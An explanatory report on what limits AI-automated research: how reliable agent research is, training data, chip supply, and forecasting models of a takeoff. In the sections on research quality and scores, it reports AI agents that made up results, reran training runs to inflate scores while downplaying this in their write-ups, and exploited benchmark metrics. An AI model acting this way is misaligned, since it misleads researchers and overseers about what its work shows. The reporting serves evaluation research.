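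We also can't calculate a speedup from the 26% figure. Suppose that 26% were a share of researchers' time, that Claude reduced this time to zero, and that nothing else got faster. Under Amdahl's law, researchers would then work at most 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be lower because researchers still supervise the tasks that Claude leads, or higher because Claude also speeds up much of their other work.

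Anthropic has argued that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research taste. People would spend most of their time setting direction, which used to be a single-digit percentage of the work, and each of them would steer far more research than before. If setting direction took 5% of the time and AI did everything else instantly, Amdahl's law would allow a 20-fold speedup. But researchers also have to spend time finding out which of the AI agents' results they can believe.

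### Judging whether it worked

Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, and checking an agent's version takes one. With unlimited agents, the researcher can check ten projects in ten days. Output is ten times as high as before if all ten are sound, five times as high if half are, and no higher if only one is. Adding more agents wouldn't change these numbers, but making the agents more reliable or the checks faster would.

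In early 2026, agents' research was not at all reliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave three agents 13 topics in computer science and let them choose ideas, run experiments and write papers with very little guidance. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent made three attempts per topic in this setup, called ResearchArena, which produced 117 papers for about $9 each.

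An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10. This fell between its averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. But the automated reviewer barely distinguished between those two groups. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. Given how widely the automated scores vary, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

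Zhang and colleagues then had AI agents review the papers again with access to the code and experiment logs. Average scores for all three systems fell, by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Finally, two of the human researchers inspected each paper and its files. The table shows the share of papers in which they found each fault.

| Fault | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings in the paper don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
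| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

None of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. Codex rarely made anything up, but it often ran a small pilot study when the question required more. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but ran too few of them, and it sometimes made up results for the others. A program can catch an invented number by comparing the paper with the logs, but a reviewer has to know something about the field to see that one small dataset can't support a general claim.

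Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was the agent's ability to design experiments, not compute. When they repeated the eight topics that need graphics chips, using Codex on much more powerful H100s, the average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. This is persuasive, since better chips don't help an agent that chooses to run a pilot study, but it doesn't show that skilled researchers have enough compute. If agents learn to design better experiments, they will have more good uses for chips, and compute may then become the limit. The test also covered only one of the three agents, and its scores came from AI reviewers that Zhang and colleagues consider too generous.

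The newer models in InnovationEval had a subtler fault. When Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't improve their results, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will, on average, be almost two points above the method's true level. Both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

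A reviewer who compared the reported score with the log of the best run would find that they matched, and would see the fault only by looking at all the runs or repeating the experiment. For every improvement its agents claimed, METR repeated the run more than 40 times. This was practical because each run took less than two minutes, but repeating a large training run that many times would not be feasible.

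At Anthropic, people already can't read everything that agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. They call human attention the bottleneck for agent output. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read all of it. Many of these employees now spend time on "meta-work", monitoring the agents' work and building tools that make it visible. Hiring managers increasingly look for judgment and autonomy rather than technical knowledge. These changes fit Baumol's argument that time and money move to whatever is still slow.

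AI can take over some of the checking. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, a system that reads and runs the code behind an agent-written paper to find claims that the code doesn't support. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a similar system, ARATest, in which agents run new experiments on researchers' original code. ARATest revealed, for example, that one paper reports a setting its released code doesn't use.

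But a claim can match the code even if the experiment was a bad test of the idea. *From Prose to Properties* states that a passing verdict "does not certify a research claim". AI reviewers also did nearly all the checking of ARATest itself, and the only people who reviewed its findings were researchers who confirmed two errors in their own papers. In the earlier example, if comparing claims with code and logs takes half of the researcher's day of checking, automating it would double the limit on output, but the researcher would still spend the other half day deciding whether the experiment answers the question.

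### Why a clear score makes research easier to automate

In the speedrun, an agent can test by itself whether a change made training faster, so it can discard failures and try again hundreds of times while its user sleeps. If the aim is to "understand why the model fails at long tasks", the agent has no such test, and someone has to read what it produced.

Researchers can also use a score to train the model. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* describes a system in which an agent edits a file, remote machines run the experiment, and the agent is trained on the resulting score, so no person has to judge its attempts. In the main test, the agent tried to improve a program that trains a small language model.

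Progress on tasks of this kind has been extremely fast. Anthropic has a benchmark in which models speed up a piece of training code. Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR's agents achieved a much smaller speedup, 1% to 1.5%, but volunteers had already been speeding up NanoGPT for almost two years and had made most of the easy improvements. A clear score makes ideas easy to test, but someone still has to come up with new ones after the obvious ones have been tried.

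Open-ended research also includes deciding what to measure. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports on a November 2026 benchmark of 25 machine learning challenges. Agents have 12 hours and H100 chips, and must devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target.

Some research questions have a clear score, but measuring it is so expensive that an agent can't do it hundreds of times. METR notes that a company may not know how well a pretraining method works on a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on training.

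Agents can also exploit a score. In METR's study, Opus 4.8 gained about half a percent by training until the model happened to reach the target and stopping there. GPT-5.5 got a similar gain by freezing part of the model just before training ended. The maintainer would have rejected both changes as too brittle, though he thought some underlying techniques were reasonable. So a company that turns a research problem into a score still needs someone to write the rules and notice when an agent exploits them.

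### Where the data comes from

Companies have the same problem when they train models, because a model learns to do whatever its training rewards.

The simplest source of training data is expert demonstration. An expert performs a task, such as finding the fault in a failed training run, and records each step for the model to learn to imitate. Each example takes an expert's time, and imitation alone rarely makes a model much better than the people it copies.

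A training environment lets the model practice instead. It consists of a task, the tools for doing it, and a grader that scores each attempt. The grader can be a program, such as a set of tests that working code should pass, or another AI model with a list of criteria. Reinforcement learning then makes the behavior that scored well more likely. If the grader has a loophole, the model learns to use it, so making a good environment takes care. It can also be slow. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the example of Mechanize, a company where one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one weakness observed in a leading model. At that rate, a thousand environments would take one engineer about twenty years. The AI company employee at the CSET workshop had generated about a thousand with AI tools, though making them quickly doesn't mean they were good.

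Companies can also learn from real use. A programmer keeps or deletes the code a model wrote, and a customer accepts its answer or complains. Nobody has to invent the task, and the outcome shows whether someone got what they wanted. But the company has to wait for that outcome. Tests on code may take seconds, a sales negotiation takes weeks, and finding out whether a new drug works can take years.

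### Does broad ability need slow contact with the world?

Reed argues that these waits would prevent a sudden jump to AI that is superhuman at everything, even if AI research were fully automated. In Reed's view, models become good at what they can practice. They are good at coding partly because the internet is full of code. For most other work, such as negotiation, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, and models learn less well from descriptions and advice than from such records.

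One reply is that better algorithms will let models learn from far less data, as people do. Reed answers that this doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Another reply is that AI could simulate the work, but researchers who have never seen a real negotiation can't tell whether a simulated one is realistic. And some information, such as what customers would pay for a new kind of product, doesn't exist until someone offers them the product. AI might instead learn on the job after deployment, but Reed doubts that anyone could develop a good method for this without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

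There is good evidence that graders made without such contact can mislead. Reed cites a finding from SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software, that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that the automatic graders accept. Coding is one of the easiest kinds of work to grade. The automated reviewer in ResearchArena is a worse case. Using its scores as a reward would probably train models to write polished papers about weak experiments.

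The best reply to Reed is that AI can generate and check much of its own practice wherever the check is reliable. A computer can run code, time a training method, and verify each step of a formal proof. SDPO itself is a way for models to learn from their own failed attempts. Skills learned in such areas may carry over to others. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar game-like settings without instructions, while Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. That gain is hard to explain if models improve only at tasks they have practiced, unless Anthropic trained Opus 5 on similar games, though in either case a game is much easier to score than a negotiation.

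Reed's argument is weaker for AI research itself. AI companies do this research themselves, so they don't have to wait for outsiders to use their models. According to KSL, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Whenever an employee corrects an agent or rejects its result, the company gets an example it could train on. Anthropic's employees also use agents for sales and contracts, so its data covers more than programming.

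If so, automated research could greatly speed up progress in coding and AI research, while progress in areas such as diplomacy or running a factory would still depend on the pace of real-world feedback. Estimates of the AI progress speedup would then depend heavily on which abilities people measured.

Even inside an AI company, some research decisions provide few examples to learn from. Agents can make thousands of small experimental choices a day and see the results soon afterwards. But a company only occasionally decides which methods to use in its largest training run, and it may wait months to see how well they worked. It also never sees how the rejected methods would have performed at that scale. People can't learn much from so few examples either, which is one reason good judgment about large runs is scarce. AI could still get better at it by learning to predict the results of large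 runs from those of small ones, but practice alone will probably improve this judgment more slowly than it improves the rest of research.

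## What does the supply of chips and data centers limit?

Even an AI system with perfect judgment about large training runs would need chips to carry them out, and more chips take months or years to arrive. This delay limits only how fast a company's compute grows. Researchers can still improve software on the chips the company already has, so the delay need not hold AI progress to roughly its present pace.

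### From an order to a working chip

AI chips pass through several companies, and the slowest step limits how fast output can grow, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others design the chips, but nearly all of them depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, for production. TSMC makes the logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three other companies make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the dies. TSMC then joins the dies and memory in a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips can't be used until a data center has enough electricity to run them. At about 1,000 watts per chip, a million chips draw a gigawatt, not counting cooling.

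Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. Installing the shipped chips took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

New chip factories are also slow to reach volume production. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, reports that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way. TSMC has just announced another factory in Tainan, Taiwan, which should reach volume production in the first half of 2028. The building for its second Arizona factory is finished, but TSMC is still installing the equipment and doesn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027.

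How long a company waits for more research compute therefore depends on how it gets it.

| Source of extra compute | What has to happen | Approximate wait for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chips that now serve customers | An internal decision | None |
| Chips already running elsewhere | A rental contract | No manufacturing or construction |
| New chips for a data center with spare space and power | Fabrication, packaging and installation | Five to seven months, if the factories have capacity |
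| A new gigawatt-scale data center | Construction and a power supply | Two years |
| A new chip factory | Construction, equipment and trial production | 15 to 20 months from announcement for TSMC's latest |

Some of these waits overlap, since a company can order chips while builders are still working on the data center. Supply can also grow quickly despite long waits. If companies ordered far more two years ago than three years ago, deliveries will rise steeply this year, however long each one took. But the waits limit how quickly companies can respond to surprises. If AI research suddenly accelerated and a company wanted ten times as many chips as it had planned, it would mostly have to take them from someone else.

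### The slowest link keeps changing

In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could get more dies by outbidding the makers of phones and other devices, but they couldn't get much more packaging or memory this way because they were already buying almost all of it.

TSMC responded by expanding its packaging capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts that capacity at roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000 to 110,000 expected by the end of 2026. As packaging became easier to get, memory became the tighter limit, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* reports that Micron, one of the three memory makers,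 has sold all its high-bandwidth memory through 2026.

Logic dies have since become scarce too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* attributes this to Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moving their newest chips to TSMC's N3 manufacturing process. So removing one bottleneck increases supply only until another limits it. Still, packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, which shows that a determined company can expand capacity quickly when the equipment exists and customers will pay for the added capacity.

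### How fast is the supply growing?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

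Higher spending explains only part of this growth. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Dividing the annual growth factor of 2.5 by 1.49 gives about 1.7, so spending on chips must have grown by roughly 70% a year. If spending stopped growing but chips kept improving at that rate, each year's sales would still provide about one and a half times as much computing power as the previous year's.

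Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the capacity of the world's total stock of chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the stock's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents grew faster because newer chips are better at running them than their raw arithmetic speed would suggest.

The hardware available for AI labor is therefore growing faster than the hardware available for many AI research experiments. An experiment that trains a small model from scratch depends mainly on arithmetic, so the 2.6-fold figure is the better guide to how many such experiments the world could run. Reinforcement learning experiments fall in between, because the model has to generate many attempts at a task before learning from them. If labor and experiment compute are complements, faster growth in the number of agents speeds up research less than that growth alone would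 suggest.

### Why global growth doesn't reveal one company's experiment compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. A leading company's compute can therefore grow faster than the world's supply if the company takes a larger share. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025.

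A rich company can get more computing power quickly by renting data centers that already exist. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic didn't have to wait two years for Colossus 1 to be built, but xAI could no longer use those chips. Anthropic's total spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that increase didn't buy extra computation, since rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% by May.

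Even a company's total compute is a poor measure of what its researchers get, because customers use much of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users in 2025, after giving a larger share to research and development in 2024. If, for example, that share fell from two thirds to a half while total compute quadrupled, compute for research and development would have tripled. Epoch AI finds that only a small fraction of research and development compute goes to final training runs rather than experiments.

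Customers also provide the money for more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helps it outbid others for compute but also commits more of that compute to customers. If its leaders believed an intelligence explosion was close, they could move chips from customers to research within days. A company that splits its compute evenly between customers and research could at most double its researchers' compute this way, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

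AI companies can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips indefinitely either. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would require global spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

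### Slow deliveries and faster software

Software can still improve on a fixed set of chips. When researchers find a more efficient way to train or run a model, the company can use it almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues point out, whereas better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Epoch AI expects companies to keep doing research and training new models even if their compute stops growing.

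New chips would add little compute during a software intelligence explosion that lasts only months. A company that quadruples its compute every year gets only about 40% more in three months. Whether this slows its software progress depends on how well extra AI labor can substitute for compute. Researchers have struggled to measure this elasticity of substitution, σ.

Suppose a company's AI labor grows a thousandfold within six months while its experiment compute doubles. With equal weights on the two and σ = 0.71, the manufacturing estimate, research would go about 9 times as fast, compared with 5 times if no new chips arrived. If σ were 2, making labor and compute substitutes, research would speed up more than 260-fold even without new chips, which would add only about 3%. At σ = 1, the new chips would add about 40%, so a delay in getting them would slow software progress without capping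 it.

Construction times therefore can't settle whether AI can accelerate quickly, because the answer also depends on σ. People who cite two-year construction times as proof that it can't are assuming that σ is low, while those who dismiss hardware because software needs no factories are assuming that σ is high.

### When AI also speeds up chip research

Better AI could help design better chips. Those chips would run more AI researchers and experiments, which would improve the software again. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model this feedback loop as several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Their main result, as summarized by Chan and colleagues, is that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate.

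A simpler version with two sectors and invented numbers shows how such a loop works. Let f_S be the share of software research that AI does, and r_S the percentage by which software eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. Let f_H and r_H be the corresponding values for hardware. Assume for now that σ between AI's tasks and people's tasks is 1, so that 1% more AI labor raises effort by f_S percent in software research and f_H percent in hardware research.

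Better software and better chips each let a company run more AI researchers. So 1% more AI labor improves software by f_S · r_S percent and chips by f_H · r_H percent, and the two improvements together increase AI labor again. Growth accelerates if this second increase is larger than the first:

f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H > 1

If the sum is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the initial boost fades. The table assumes that r_S is 0.9 and r_H is 5.

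| AI's share of software research | AI's share of hardware research | Sum | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.90 | The boost fades |
| 100% | 5% | 1.15 | Growth accelerates |
| 50% | 5% | 0.70 | The boost fades |
| 50% | 15% | 1.20 | Growth accelerates |

With these numbers, fully automating software research can't sustain an explosion by itself, but also automating 5% of hardware research is enough to sustain one. Someone who studied each sector separately would miss this, because neither loop accelerates alone. The result depends on very high returns to hardware research. If r_H were 1, the same 5% would bring the sum only to 0.95.

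The condition also does not determine how long the acceleration takes. With 5% of hardware research automated, a thousand times as much AI labor would raise the effort in hardware research by only about 40%, and a million times as much would only double it. TSMC would still have to manufacture any better chips that resulted. Meanwhile, software progress would be slowing, since its own loop is below 1. An explosion of this kind would probably take many years to get going and would look ordinary at first.

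Bottlenecks greatly weaken the effect of automating 5% of hardware research. If σ between the automated tasks and the rest is 0.5, this automation can never raise the output of hardware research by more than about 11%, however much AI labor is available. As AI labor becomes abundant, hardware's contribution to the sum disappears, so the sum falls back to 0.9 and the boost still fades.

That limit rises as AI takes over more of the tasks, so the pace of automation matters. As in the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year would bring steady growth rather than acceleration. Progress would keep accelerating only if automation itself sped up until no essential human tasks remained. Better AI might well speed up automation in this way, but Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they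 will hold back the rest.

The version with bottlenecks seems more realistic for chips, because much hardware research consists of making things and testing whether they work. TSMC plans to start using ASML's newest type of lithography machine only in 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. TSMC's next major manufacturing process, A14, should enter trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. AI might shorten these schedules by predicting which designs and settings will work, so that engineers need fewer trials. But even if an AI system finished a better chip design in an afternoon and TSMC started making it immediately, the first chips would take at least four months to ship.

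## How do forecasting models represent the steps AI cannot yet do?

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research depend on assumptions about the steps that still slow that research. For example, people choose the experiments, chips take months to arrive, and training runs take weeks. A forecaster can give such a step its own term in an equation, include its effect in a guessed number, or leave it out, and this choice can change the forecast by years.

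Most of these models use a version of one equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

dS/dt = R · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and β describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The models differ mainly in how they calculate R from people, AI labor and compute. A step that AI can't do limits R, which is a separate effect from the diminishing returns that β describes.

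### How do diminishing returns differ from a bottleneck?

If a company doubles its research effort and keeps it there, software at first improves twice as fast. But the company gets through the easy improvements sooner, so the pace falls. Eventually software improves at almost the same percentage rate as it would have without the extra effort, though from a higher level.

A bottleneck limits the research effort itself. If a person has to approve every experiment, a thousand times as much AI labor might only double R. The company can remove this bottleneck by automating or dropping the approval, but diminishing returns can't be removed. The company can only overcome them by increasing its effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder.

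Researchers measure this with the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. In the equation above, r is 1/β. Once AI does all the research, better software means more AI labor, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists wide ranges around these estimates, from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models and from 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision. An older estimate for computer chess is about 0.8.

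Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The equation shows how much this depends on r. The table's figures rest on three assumptions: AI does all the research, AI researchers never duplicate each other's work, and software efficiency initially triples each year.

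| r | Time for each doubling of efficiency | Efficiency gain before the pace is tenfold | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | Never happens | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | 1,000,000-fold | 4.9 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter than the last | 130-fold | 1.7 years |

A year and a half therefore requires a value near the top of the range or a faster start. These figures also assume that experiment compute keeps pace with AI labor. If it doesn't, the compute bottleneck can push the effective return below 1, so that progress slows even where diminishing returns alone would have let it accelerate.

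### Models of the whole economy

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early attempt to combine these elements. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three core CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The design builds on work by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In the model, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows, and people do the rest. Software research also needs compute for experiments.

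The model's user must specify how much effective compute it would take to automate all tasks, and how much less would automate the first 20%. The gap between these two numbers determines how long people remain a bottleneck. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a hundredfold gap takes two years to cross and a 10,000-fold gap takes four. With Davidson's original settings, AI could do every task by about 2040. Compute then grew and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with updated inputs the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

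Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model also covers the whole economy. Investment pays for compute, compute makes AI more capable, AI automates tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more investment. A task that AI can't do therefore limits output directly, and the lower output slows further progress by leaving less money for chips. With its median settings, GATE predicts full automation in 2034. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, and Davidson's model uses a similar value. Both values rest on estimates for whole economies, which may be a poor guide to what limits an AI company.

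### From milestones to equations

The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small forecasting group published in April 2025, lists milestones from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters guessed how long human researchers would need alone, then divided that time by how many times faster AI would make the research. If people would need ten years and AI made research 20 times as fast, crossing the gap would take six months. The forecast has no production function for research, so slow experiments and scarce data affect the result only if the forecasters accounted for them in their guesses.

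The group later found several problems in its forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The old model ignored diminishing returns, implying that if AI doubled the pace of software research, the growth rate of efficiency would double forever. It also overstated the effect of weaker AI systems on research, partly because of a bug. Its replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, moved the date from January 2027 to December 2031 with median settings. Smaller effects from early automation, including the correction for diminishing returns, account for about two of the five years. Adding experiment compute as an input accounts for about one year, and assuming slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about another. Changes to other parameters explain the rest.

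The AI Futures Model builds up research effort in stages. It starts with coding, which it divides into many tasks with an elasticity of about 0.33, so a few tasks that AI does badly can hold up the rest. It then discounts parallel work by taking roughly the square root, which makes a hundred times as many coders worth about as much as coders who work ten times as fast. A CES function combines the result with experiment compute, at an elasticity of about 0.87, to give experiment throughput X. Finally,

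R = T · X

where T is research taste, or how much researchers learn from each experiment. The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1. In the original version, the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile was 3.7.

Because taste multiplies everything else in the model, scarce compute never limits its value. Doubling taste doubles research effort even if the company gets no more chips, while repeatedly doubling coding labor has less and less effect. This is reasonable for modest improvements in taste, since better-chosen experiments yield more from the same hardware, but the model also assumes it for much larger ones. If taste keeps rising as it does within the human range, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have nearly 50 times that researcher's taste. The estimate of the human range comes partly from a survey of 12 people.

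The model treats the work left to people differently in coding and in research taste. The automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve whose upper limit is 105%, so at some level of capability no coding is left for people. This leads to a milestone called the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In taste, AI replaces whichever researchers it outperforms. Average taste rises slowly while AI replaces only the worst researchers, then quickly once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

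In 38% of simulations with one forecaster's original settings, better taste was enough to make progress accelerate after full automation, even without more coding or chips. With median settings, however, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last if only taste improved.

### What changed in the latest update

The model originally used METR's time horizon to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Forecasters disagree about how long the horizon must be for AI to replace all coders, and about whether it will keep doubling at a constant rate.

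*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is 2 now and would be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, with a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Using the full model's requirement of 32 would add less than four months. The forecast is therefore much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the exact uplift required.

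With this approach, the forecasters don't have to identify which parts of coding resist automation, because those parts already hold down the measured uplift. But a step that isn't yet a bottleneck has no effect on the trend. One of the forecasters suspects that AI's ability to reason carefully and its trustworthiness may improve more slowly than its technical skills, which would slow the growth in uplift.

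The update also adds a requirement that a company train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. This delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Data still has no separate term, and is assumed to improve in proportion to algorithms. The forecasters correct for some of these gaps by judgement. One pushes the dates back because of possible data shortages. Another gives a 25% chance that unknown steps which must happen in order would stretch any takeoff to at least six months. The forecasters also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts leave out deliberate delays such as waiting for a safety approval.

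### A simpler model that never reaches full automation

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. Research effort is

R = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ

In this model, L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of tasks that AI has automated, and C is compute. Automated tasks take no human time, so researchers concentrate on the rest, as in Amdahl's law. Unlike the AI Futures Model, this model lets f approach but never reach 100%, and it doesn't separate research taste from coding.

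METR describes the model as deliberately conservative, because some human work always remains and AI can't substitute for it. The assumption that labor and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function is less conservative, because a shortage of one doesn't limit how far the other can raise output. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

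Most of that growth comes from chips. In the middle of METR's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. With these values, raising f from its early 2026 level to 99% would alone multiply research effort by only 2.4. METR's schedule for compute, which rises roughly a thousandfold by 2035, multiplies research effort by more than 100. The model therefore shows how the human share might shrink to 1% while new chips keep arriving, but not that AI could accelerate research on a fixed supply of chips.

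METR expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down. The agreement between its model and the AI Futures Model is only weak support for this, because METR built its model from the AI Futures Model and both assume that automation rises smoothly as effective compute grows. METR also says that testing its model on past data probably isn't feasible, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

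The table compares the five models. "Folded in" means that a step affects the forecast only through a more general number, such as the overall rate of software progress.

| | Davidson's model | GATE | AI 2027 takeoff forecast | AI Futures Model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to research | Human and AI labor, compute | Compute and research investment | Human research time, AI speedup | Coding labor, experiment compute, taste | Human labor, automated share, compute |
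| Elasticity (σ) between tasks | 0.5 to 0.67 | 0.61 | None | 0.33 within coding | 0 |
| Labor and experiment compute | CES function | No separate elasticity | Not modeled | σ of 0.87 | σ of 1 |
| How automation rises | With effective compute, to 100% | With effective compute, to 100% | By milestones | S-curve that passes 100% | S-curve that never reaches 100% |
| Research judgement | Part of general tasks | Part of general tasks | A later milestone | Separate | Part of general tasks |
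| Run time | Left out | Left out | Folded in | Training runs, since 2026 | Left out |
| Data | Folded in | Folded in | Folded in | Grows with algorithms | Folded in |
| Evaluating results | Part of general tasks | Part of general tasks | Folded in | Part of taste | Part of general tasks |
| Company decisions | Left out | Left out | Folded in | Research choices only | Left out |
| Chip supply | Depends on hardware research and spending | Depends on investment | Fixed | Set in advance | Set in advance |

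None of the five models has a separate term for the time a company takes to approve a training run or release a model for internal use. These delays could be short, but a forecaster can't tell from the models whether they are.

### What if the human share keeps shrinking?

Tadepalli's model concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. As AI improves, it becomes capable of a larger share of research tasks and more efficient at those it can already do, so each chip supplies more AI labor on them. People always keep some tasks, but their share shrinks with every improvement.

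If h is the share of tasks that only people can do, then unlimited AI labor can multiply research output by at most

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

This is the same limit as in the case where people can move their time to the remaining tasks. If h stays at 10% and σ is 0.61, research can become at most about 370 times as fast. That speedup happens only once, while diminishing returns keep making each improvement harder, so progress eventually slows. If h keeps shrinking, the limit keeps rising, and progress can continue to accelerate even if research is never fully automated.

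More AI labor is also necessary. The table uses Tadepalli's formula to compare a company whose chips can supply 5,000 times as much labor as its human researchers (an illustrative figure) with one that has unlimited AI labor.

| Share only people can do | Research output, AI labor of 5,000 | Research output, unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 290 | 370 |
| 1% | 4,300 | 130,000 |
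| 0.1% | 5,000 | 49 million |

While people do half of the tasks, extra AI labor adds almost nothing, and automating more tasks brings huge gains. Once people do only 1% of them, automating more hardly helps because the available AI labor is now spread across nearly all of the work, and the company needs more efficient AI instead.

An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve faster than research gets harder. Tadepalli expresses each as a return, which has to exceed 1:

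efficiency return = g_E / g_R

capability return = g_H / ((1−σ) · g_R)

Here g_E is the growth rate of AI efficiency, g_H is the rate at which the human share shrinks, and g_R is the growth rate of research effort.

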